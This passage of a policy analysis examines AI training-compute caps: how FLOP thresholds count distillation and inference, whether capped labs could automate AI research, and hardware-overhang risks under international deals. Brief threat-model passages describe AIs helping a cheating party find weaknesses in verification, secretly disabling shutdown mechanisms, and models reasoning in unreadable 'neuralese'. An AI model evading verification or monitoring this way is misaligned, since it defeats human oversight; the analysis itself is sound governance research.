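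The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Act's first amendment, in July 2026, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) announced new guidance on these models in the same month, so some details may have changed. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 1e25 threshold. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass it.

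### One model under all five definitions

Suppose a developer owns an old model with 500 billion parameters, which took 3e25 FLOP to train, and a newer one with 2 trillion parameters, which took 4.8e26 FLOP and so just fits within the example's starting allowance. The newer model writes a million answers of a million tokens each. The developer keeps the best 10,000 tokens of each answer and fine-tunes the old model on them.

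By the usual rule of thumb, writing the answers takes 2 × (2 × 10¹²) × 10¹², or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰, or 3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Definition | What the regulator counts | Total FLOP | Within the 5e26 allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Nothing, because there is no new pre-training | 0 | Yes |
| Final run | The fine-tuning | 3e22 | Yes |
| Weight ancestry | The fine-tuning and the old model's training | 3.0e25 | Yes |
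| Full ancestry | All of that, plus writing the answers and training the large model | 5.1e26 | No |
| Company total | The fine-tuning and the answers, among everything else that year | 4e24 out of about 5e27 | Depends on a separate limit |

Depending on the definition, the same model uses anywhere from none of the allowance to slightly more than all of it. Only full ancestry puts it over the limit, almost entirely because that definition includes the large model's training, which was itself lawful. The million-token answers are the new ingredient, but they add less than 1% of the allowance under any definition. If the developer had bought the answers from another company, its own total for the year would have risen by only 3e22.

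Under the EU's guidelines, the developer would count the compute used to train the old model, generate the answers and do the fine-tuning, about 3.4e25 FLOP in total. The Act would presume systemic risk because the total is above 1e25 FLOP, though the old model's training alone would have passed that threshold. If another company owned the old model, the developer would become a new provider only if it used more than 1e25 FLOP on its modification, and it used 4e24.

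The fine-tuned model would be well below California's 1e26 threshold, but the large model would be above it. MIRI's agreement would have prohibited both original runs. If the models already existed, the fine-tuning would need approval because it exceeds 1e22, but it would be under the 1e23 limit on post-training.

New York's original distillation clause might also have missed the case. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 1e26 FLOP. At that rate, generating the answers would cost about $4 million and the fine-tuning about $30,000, which together fall short of the clause's $5 million threshold. But inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the real cost could well be higher.

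### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep FLOP thresholds and correct them for the compute each technique saves. They count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, because most fine-tuning is tiny and regulators couldn't track it all. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

For distillation and similar reuse, they offer two options. A regulator could treat every student of a teacher above the threshold as above it too. This would also cover an "incognito" teacher, which the developer trains only to teach other models and never releases, provided that inspectors look for models in internal use. Alternatively, the regulator could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models. For models expanded from smaller ones, they would lower the American threshold of 1e26 to 5e25, or to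 2e25 to be cautious.

A tenfold reduction would be severe under a growth cap, because it equals five years of permitted growth, compared with two for the 60% saving they report for distillation. Yet the fine-tuned model in the worked case would pass all of their tests, because its fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute, its teacher is within the allowance, and its 3.0e25 FLOP is below even a tenth of the allowance.

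They propose converting inference compute into training compute. In their example, a developer runs a model trained with 1e24 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP per request, instead of the usual 1e11 or so. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four. They estimate that the increase is worth about two orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model would count as 1e26 FLOP.

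Counting inference would include the largest substitute, but a developer could no longer calculate the total before training, because it would depend on how people later use the model. The total would also depend on the task. In maths and coding, where inference replaces the most training compute, models trained with as little as 1e22 FLOP could reach the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that regulators could monitor the hundreds of models involved.

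*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper by Caparelli Piochi at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes keeping the FLOP count unchanged and adding duties for when people use the model. A developer would declare the longest reasoning it allows per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that setting, and keep full logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi argues that tests run with a small reasoning budget no longer reflect the model customers get. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5e24 FLOP, well under the European and American thresholds.

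The paper itself shows a weakness in the declaration. An agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task, so a limit per call is a poor guide to total use, and a limit per task would be more informative. Anyone running an open-weight model can choose their own limit, so for those models the paper proposes only disclosure in the documentation. Caparelli Piochi also leaves distillation outside the reforms but suggests that developers disclose which models theirs learned from. A regulator could use those disclosures to build an ancestry graph.

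All three reforms suit a threshold better than a growth cap. Under a cap, the regulator would learn from the tests how capable a model had become through substitutes for training compute, but the developer could still use the model unless the regulator also limited measured capability.

### Whether the count is still a useful proxy

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considers compute thresholds ineffective. Pistillo and Villalobos quote two earlier critics. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected that thresholds don't account for many techniques that greatly improve performance. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, warned that a threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without making their models less dangerous.

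Results from late 2025 support these critics. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Of the two, only Grok 4 exceeds the EU's threshold by Epoch AI's estimates, although the Commission would also count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data that those estimates leave out.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the training compute figure only as a first filter. Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind largely agree, partly because auditors can check the figures after training and compare them between companies. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. A filter doesn't need to rank every model correctly as long as it catches the leaders. This one would have caught Grok 4 and GPT-5, and Kimi K2 Thinking,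 released months later, surpassed neither by much, if at all.

But the same article warns that FLOP counts may get worse even at this. If better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. The harder problem is that developers keep adding new stages to training, and nobody knows well how much capability each stage adds per FLOP or how the stages interact. A plain sum counts a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pre-training, even though RL's early gains are much larger.

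According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European law lets the Commission designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and lets a provider above that threshold argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. A growth cap based only on FLOP has neither way of correcting mistakes, so Ball's criticism applies more strongly to it than to the thresholds he was criticising.

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. Epoch AI and its co-writers also mention rules for whole organisations as a way to avoid disputes about what counts as training. SB 53 already does this in part, because its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A spending or revenue test identifies the companies that need supervision more reliably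 than a FLOP count does, but it doesn't limit the size of their training runs.

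## Whether a capped developer could still automate AI research

Few definitions of training compute count research experiments, so a developer that can't train a larger model could use its spare chips to automate research. Its existing models would write code, run experiments and look for better methods, which the developer would use to train its next model within the cap. If this worked well enough, the improvements could make up for the compute lost to the cap.

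That depends on whether existing models can do AI research when a developer runs them in large numbers, and on whether the developer can turn their results into more capable models without exceeding the allowance. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- Models can do research tasks if they get enough inference compute.
- A capped developer has enough inference compute to run them at scale.
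- Progress does not need ever larger experiments.
- The discoveries make models more capable at the same training FLOP.

### What AI agents can do in research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

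OpenAI's figures show that its research organisation uses agents heavily, but that the agents still often need human help. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. They succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

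Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Speeding up one step also helps less if the others stay slow. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it instant, the project finishes only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

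*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct independent test of open-ended research by AI. Two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of a different unpublished paper. Each had six days, $3,000 of inference and GPUs for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

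The two agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their hypotheses resembled the human authors' first ideas, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and wrote up negative results instead. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their inference budget unspent, so more compute would not have helped them.

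Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work, though a second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. More importantly, Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a number that software can measure, such as training speed.

Agents do better at the second kind of work, but their gains there can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run.

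Under a training cap, developers would keep these models, but better ones would arrive more slowly. Nobody knows whether better research judgment requires larger pre-training runs. RL might also improve that judgment. An AI reviewer that checked the agents' drafts never accepted one, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. A reliable AI reviewer could provide the scores that RL needs, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

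### Compute for automated researchers

Inference compute is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power of AI chips grew 2.6x. Individual companies' compute has grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users.

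Suppose the developer in the running example uses a tenth of its total compute to run the earlier 913-billion-parameter model as a researcher. Chips are perhaps half as efficient at generating text as they are at pre-training, which leaves about 2.5e26 FLOP in the first year. That would support almost 90,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second all year. After three years, the same share would support about 2.3 million agents. The real numbers would be lower, because agents also use compute to read long files and their own earlier work.

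Demand for compute could still outrun supply. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, it would grow 4.6x in just over two months. Separately, Epoch AI thought a compute shortage was probably near, particularly for the long texts that agents process. Companies with paying customers would have to choose between serving them and running more automated researchers.

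A cap on training runs would ease this shortage by freeing chips. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August 2026, when it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, over the model's possible cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to RL on other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This was only one week at one company, and the restriction was a security measure rather than a cap on training.

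### The dispute over experimental compute

Automated researchers need to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If each new idea needs its own share of compute, millions of extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whether a capped developer could still automate AI research depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Suppose that a third of research spending goes to labour and the rest to compute. Under a common economic formula, in which each input's effect on output matches its share of spending, ten times as much labour with the same compute would multiply research output by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, the extra labour would add nothing.

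Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who have written about software feedback loops for Forethought, are more optimistic about automation's power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), they and two co-authors simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread to enough tasks quickly enough. Because the result assumes fast automation, it doesn't show whether today's bottlenecks would be overcome.

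Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure substitution between labour and compute directly, using changes in their relative prices at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, have argued that experiments are needed. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

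Adding researchers may bring diminishing returns even with plenty of compute. In standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In a report described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, disputes this assumption because people or agents have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. He argues that these limits could delay or prevent explosive growth.

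A cap on each run would ease the experimental bottleneck in one respect. Researchers usually test an idea in small runs and hope that it still works at full size, because they have enough compute for only a few full-size tests. In the running example, the developer's total compute equals ten runs of the permitted size in the first year and about 68 after three years. If half of that compute goes to research, it is enough for about 34 full-size runs after three years, so the automated researchers could test many ideas at the size of the next model. They could not learn what works at larger sizes, but the developer couldn't lawfully train a larger model anyway.

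### Discoveries that work inside the allowance

Whether a discovery helps a capped developer depends on whether it makes a model of the permitted size more capable. Algorithmic efficiency, the multiplier in effective compute, measures this. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of its growth, including 3x a year for pre-training, and 3.5x and 10x a year for all stages of training.

Without a cap, if training compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. Under the example's cap, it grows 4.7x. To make up the difference, methods would have to improve about 9.5x a year, slightly more than two ordinary years of progress in one. If methods normally improve 10x a year, progress would have to be about 1.5 times as fast. Automated research would therefore have to sustain algorithmic progress at roughly 1.5 to 2 times its normal rate to offset the cap.

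A one-time gain in productivity would not speed up progress permanently, because ideas get harder to find. Research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency. If the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported were real and applied to all research, it would eventually multiply efficiency by four, equal to three years of permitted growth at 0.2 OOM a year. After that, progress would return to its old pace unless research effort kept growing faster than before.

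Not every method works at every size. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pre-training methods have been improving by 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the frontier. Part of the usual estimate therefore reflects methods that help only because runs kept growing. An extreme version makes the problem clear:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, capability (C) depends on the quality of algorithms (A) and training compute (T), but better algorithms help only until A equals T. From then on, capability is T². If the cap lets training compute grow 1.58x a year, capability can then grow at most 2.5x a year, however many discoveries the automated researchers make. Under the usual assumption that C = A × T, it would grow 4.7x a year.

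The 1.5x a year at small scale is probably lower than a developer could achieve by trying, because companies had little incentive to find methods that improve small runs when compute was growing quickly. A developer under a long-lasting cap would have a strong incentive, and its automated researchers could test such methods easily. Academic groups with few chips already do some work of this kind. Nobody has measured how much faster progress at small scale could be.

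Better data, better RL tasks and more efficient inference methods mostly work at the training size the cap permits. AI agents may also find them easier to improve, because software can often check the results quickly. New model architectures are harder to check and may show their value only in large training runs. A developer could save new architectures it discovers for use after the cap ends.

Progress on the easy parts also has a limit. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute. If agents cut the first stage's compute by 90%, the total falls to 55% of the original, a gain of 1.8x. Removing that stage completely would give only a 2x gain until they also improved the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect automation to bring growth spurts that fade when the remaining stages start to limit progress.

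### When software progress would sustain itself

In the most worrying case, AI would speed up its own improvement without any growth in training compute or human labour. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it would make a cap on training compute much weaker. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that it requires

(return to research) × (research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

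The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return is about 1. Each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency raises the index by about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, the condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

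They estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself but has been getting stronger.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If efficiency grew 10x a year instead of 3x while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other uncertainties point the opposite way. A slope of 6.5 implies a gain of about 15 index points from a tenfold rise in compute, but the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 brought only 11.4, even with better methods. A slope that fits those two models would put the threshold at 20% or more.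 If the true productivity gain was twofold, each index point raised productivity by only about 4%.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating research effort per index point from spending, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to inference by the value of a smarter model relative to more copies. Using estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson, they put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, inference would have to take half of research spending at the high end of that range and all of it at the low end.

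No company publishes the share of its research compute that it uses for inference. That share is probably still low, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A cap could push the inference share up further, since a developer with idle chips has more compute available for agents. This is the clearest way a training cap might strengthen the feedback loop while limiting the size of each model.

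A capped developer could recover some of the progress lost to the cap by running more agents and experiments, even if the loop didn't sustain itself. The condition for a self-sustaining loop assumes that all other inputs stop growing, but the developer's chips for experiments and agents would keep increasing. The acceleration could also be narrow. If it relied on tasks that software can check, models might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and algorithm design while other abilities lagged behind.

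### How quickly the loop could run

Ord examines the fastest possible feedback loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He begins with a standard model in which A is the efficiency of AI systems that do all the research, and the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, where

r = 1 + λ − β.

λ is at most 1 and measures how much extra researchers help once some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ equals β, efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is larger, the curve rises towards infinity at a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord uses this as a sign that the model must break down before then, since nothing physical becomes infinite.

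The return to research in the previous calculation is the ratio λ / β, so the estimate of about 1 puts fully automated research almost exactly on the boundary between steady exponential growth and explosive growth. The 10x figure for efficiency would put it well into the explosive range. Neither result allows for a shortage of experimental compute, because the model counts labour as the only input to research.

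Ord's main point is that improvement comes in steps. A company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. He calls the time for one round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any date, so there can't be a singularity however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default for a strong feedback loop.

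A singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough that their total length stays finite. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of their speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the total approaches four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a sequence as highly unlikely to continue, because AI can't keep shortening training and chip production indefinitely.

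A cap on the size of each run would reduce the improvement from each round, but it might shorten the rounds. If the developer in the running example could use all its chips for one permitted run, the run would take about five weeks in the first year and about five days after three years. No developer can use all its chips that way, and it would still have to design, post-train and test the model, but pre-training would no longer determine how long a round takes. Some loops need no pre-training, as when an AI system fine-tunes its own weights or improves the software around it.

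A rule could instead lengthen the rounds. Amodei has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. This would allow at most four to six such rounds a year, however much compute the developer had.

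## The hardware that builds up under a cap

Developers could use the chips that a cap keeps out of large training runs for automated research, but they could also put them into a very large run if the cap ended or if they decided to break it. A hardware overhang is compute that a rule keeps out of training but that developers could quickly use for training if the rule ended. Critics of pauses and caps fear that an overhang would replace steady progress with a sudden jump. Safety researchers would then have less time with each new generation of models, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

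### Idle chips, busy chips and unused methods

A growth cap would probably leave few idle chips, the simplest kind of overhang, because chips are expensive and other buyers want them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Most of the chips that build up under a cap would be busy with inference, RL or experiments. Moving inference chips to training would cost a developer revenue. Some of those chips may also be spread over many small data centres, while a large pre-training run works best on closely connected chips. Chips built only for inference couldn't be used for the run at all. Research chips would be the quickest to move, as when OpenAI shifted RL chips to other models within a week in August 2026.

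A software overhang consists of algorithms that developers know about but don't use. A cap on FLOP doesn't prohibit any algorithm, so its software overhang would mostly be methods that help only in runs larger than the cap allows. If algorithms improve 2.5x a year at the frontier and 1.5x at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, three years of such methods would be equivalent to about 4.6 times as much compute. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers can't fully test a method that needs a larger run than the cap allows.

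### How large the jump could be

After three years in the running example, the allowance has grown 3.98x and the developer's compute 27x. The largest run the cap allows has therefore fallen from 20% of the developer's yearly compute to 3%. If the developer went back to using 20% on one run when the cap ended, it could train with 27 / 3.98, or about 6.8, times as much compute as the cap allowed. That increase equals more than four years of growth under the cap, or about 14 months on the old trend of 5x a year.

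If compute grows by a factor of G each year, the jump after t years is (G / 1.58)^t. The table shows the jump for four growth rates.

| Yearly growth | What has grown at this rate | Compute after 3 years | Jump after 3 years | Jump after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | New AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 15.6x | 3.9x | 9.8x |
| 3x | The example's developer | 27x | 6.8x | 24x |
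| 3.3x | All AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2022 | 36x | 9.0x | 39x |
| 4x | OpenAI's compute, in 2024 and 2025 | 64x | 16x | 102x |

The two worldwide figures, both from Epoch AI, measure different things. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The 3.3x is the growth of the total stock and includes the surge of 2023. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will also settle near 2.5x, so the first row is the better guess for the world as a whole.

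Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the global total only for a while. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of global compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow little faster than global supply.

The jump could also be larger than in the table, because a developer in a hurry might use a larger share of its compute than before. If the developer in the example raised that share from 10% to 30%, its run would be 20 times the allowance. But the run would occupy all of its chips for more than three and a half months, so the new model would not appear immediately.

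Over time, more companies could also make such a jump. After three years, a company with 15% of the leader's compute could train at the full allowance by using a tenth of its compute for the run, as the leader did at the start.

### The "dry tinder" critique of Plan A

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates. In the scenario, the two governments hold back dangerous algorithms but let the supply of chips grow. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

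Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* likens the chips that would accumulate under a cap to flammable buildings in the path of a fire. Plan A projects that the world's compute will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 OOM would increase compute about 100x by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 OOM would increase it roughly another 100x by 2040.

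The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5², or 25, times as fast as in 2030. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴, or roughly 600, times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

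Unused algorithms would build up too. Companies could research new ones but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A company that broke the deal could adopt all the prohibited ones almost immediately.

Forethought expects this to make the deal less stable. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, every participant would have a reason to cheat before somebody else did. If the deal then collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made the deal. Forethought grants that this matters little if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway. It matters much more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, since the extra chips would then create the danger.

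### Does ten times the compute mean five times the speed?

The fivefold estimate means speed grows with roughly the 0.7th power of compute, which already allows for some diminishing returns. The estimate is plausible if the extra chips run both more automated researchers and more experiments, so that neither limits the other. But the calculation for 2040 multiplies the estimate by itself four times, so the result is very sensitive to its value.

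| Assumption | Speed-up by 2033 | Speed-up by 2040 | Length in 2040 of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x per tenfold increase | 25x | 625x | 14 hours |
| 3x per tenfold increase | 9x | 81x | 4.5 days |
| 2x per tenfold increase | 4x | 16x | 23 days |
| 5x, but a tenth of the original time can't shrink | 7.4x | 9.9x | 37 days |

The last row accounts for steps that more chips can't speed up, such as an experiment that has to wait for an earlier result, or the generation time that Ord describes. If such steps make up a tenth of the original year, the explosion takes at least about five weeks.

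Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there are no data to show which row is closest. The figure of less than a day seems the least credible, because it leaves almost no time for steps that must happen one after another. But even a few weeks would give governments very little time to respond.

By the fivefold rule, the 27-fold growth in the running example would make an explosion about ten times as fast after three years as at the start. Chips would build up without a cap too, so the cap isn't responsible for all of this speedup. Without a cap, though, developers would put many of the new chips into larger training runs as they arrived, and people would see the resulting models one generation at a time.

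### Threatening to destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth in compute reversible. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the two sides might otherwise race with 10 to 100 times as much compute as they had before the deal.

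Under the plan, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. Kokotajlo hopes that governments could destroy data centres in third countries without bloodshed or a world war. The plan's term for this threat is mutually assured compute destruction.

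*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. This deterrent relies on data centres already being fairly easy to sabotage, whereas Plan A would make them vulnerable by agreement.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work, for three reasons:

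- **Detection may be too slow.** If it takes several days, the explosion may already be over, or the cheater may have copied its model weights and algorithms to safety. Millions of expert-level AIs could help the cheater find weaknesses in the verification system.
- **Destruction may be too slow.** The cheater could send troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Adding countries makes this harder. If some European data centres were within reach of only the United States and others of only China, neither could stop Europe alone.
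- **The other side may not go through with it.** This is Forethought's greatest concern. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from destroying the cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own in return.

China would have a particularly weak reason to attack. Plan A projects that in 2040 China will have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. Of the chips in protected storage, China would have 8% and the United States 80%. If the two countries destroyed each other's unprotected chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. An attack would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up much of the physical economy.

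As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy.

In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the plan's team estimates about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040. The same person gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected by then, partly because it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. On these estimates, an open collapse is a much greater danger than a secret project, and the overhang would make a collapse worse.

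### Holding hardware fixed while software advances

Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and developers would slowly improve AI through better software. No new chips would build up, so if the deal broke, the race that followed would be slower. This policy would also be easier to reverse, because governments could later allow more chips, whereas governments that had let hardware grow would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories.

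One drawback of limiting compute is that progress through hardware is probably safer than progress through better algorithms. A developer with plenty of compute can run huge models that reason in readable text. With little compute, it has more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than chips. To reduce that risk, Forethought suggests tighter security and algorithms that work only at large scale or on particular hardware.

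In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter favours a similar "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the compute supply and let algorithms advance. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another fears that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third replies that such a discovery is unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source for this figure.

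AI capability could rise a long way even on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, which equals 65 years of growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models an explosion in which the compute for experiments never grows. It is uncertain whether research automation could sustain itself this way, but if it could, a freeze on chips would delay the explosion without preventing it.

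Unlike Plan A, the growth cap in the running example lets developers buy as many chips as they like and use any algorithm they find, and it carries no threat of destruction. However, the example developer's compute grows 3x a year, more slowly than the roughly 5x a year that Plan A expects for the world in the plan's early years.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

All these calculations assume that the supply of chips keeps growing under the rule. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) questions this, because AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPU chips. If rules reduced the demand for chips, companies would make fewer and improve them more slowly.

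A cap on the largest runs would have only a small direct effect on demand for AI hardware. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Google's and Meta's frontier AI teams probably still leaves the total below half. The rest runs other companies' language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose ads and posts on social media. If developers that together had a quarter of the world's compute each used a tenth of their own compute for their largest run, those runs would account for 2.5% of global compute.

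Substitution could even increase demand for chips, since a capped developer would want more of them for longer reasoning, RL and experiments. Customers were already paying for more inference on existing models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The greater threat to chip purchases is a loss of confidence among investors. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need savings or outside money to keep expanding at this rate, and lenders might be more cautious if they expected slower AI progress.

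A cap would therefore probably slow chip purchases somewhat without stopping them. If the example developer's compute grew 2x a year instead of 3x, the jump after three years would be 2x instead of 6.8x.

### Could a cap keep pace with hardware?

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* is the 2023 proposal behind the example's growth rate. One commenter on it argued that a cap should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Otherwise, the commenter said, there would be a constant large overhang, and somebody could easily rush ahead. Another commenter replied that 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a doubling every 18 months, already meets this condition.

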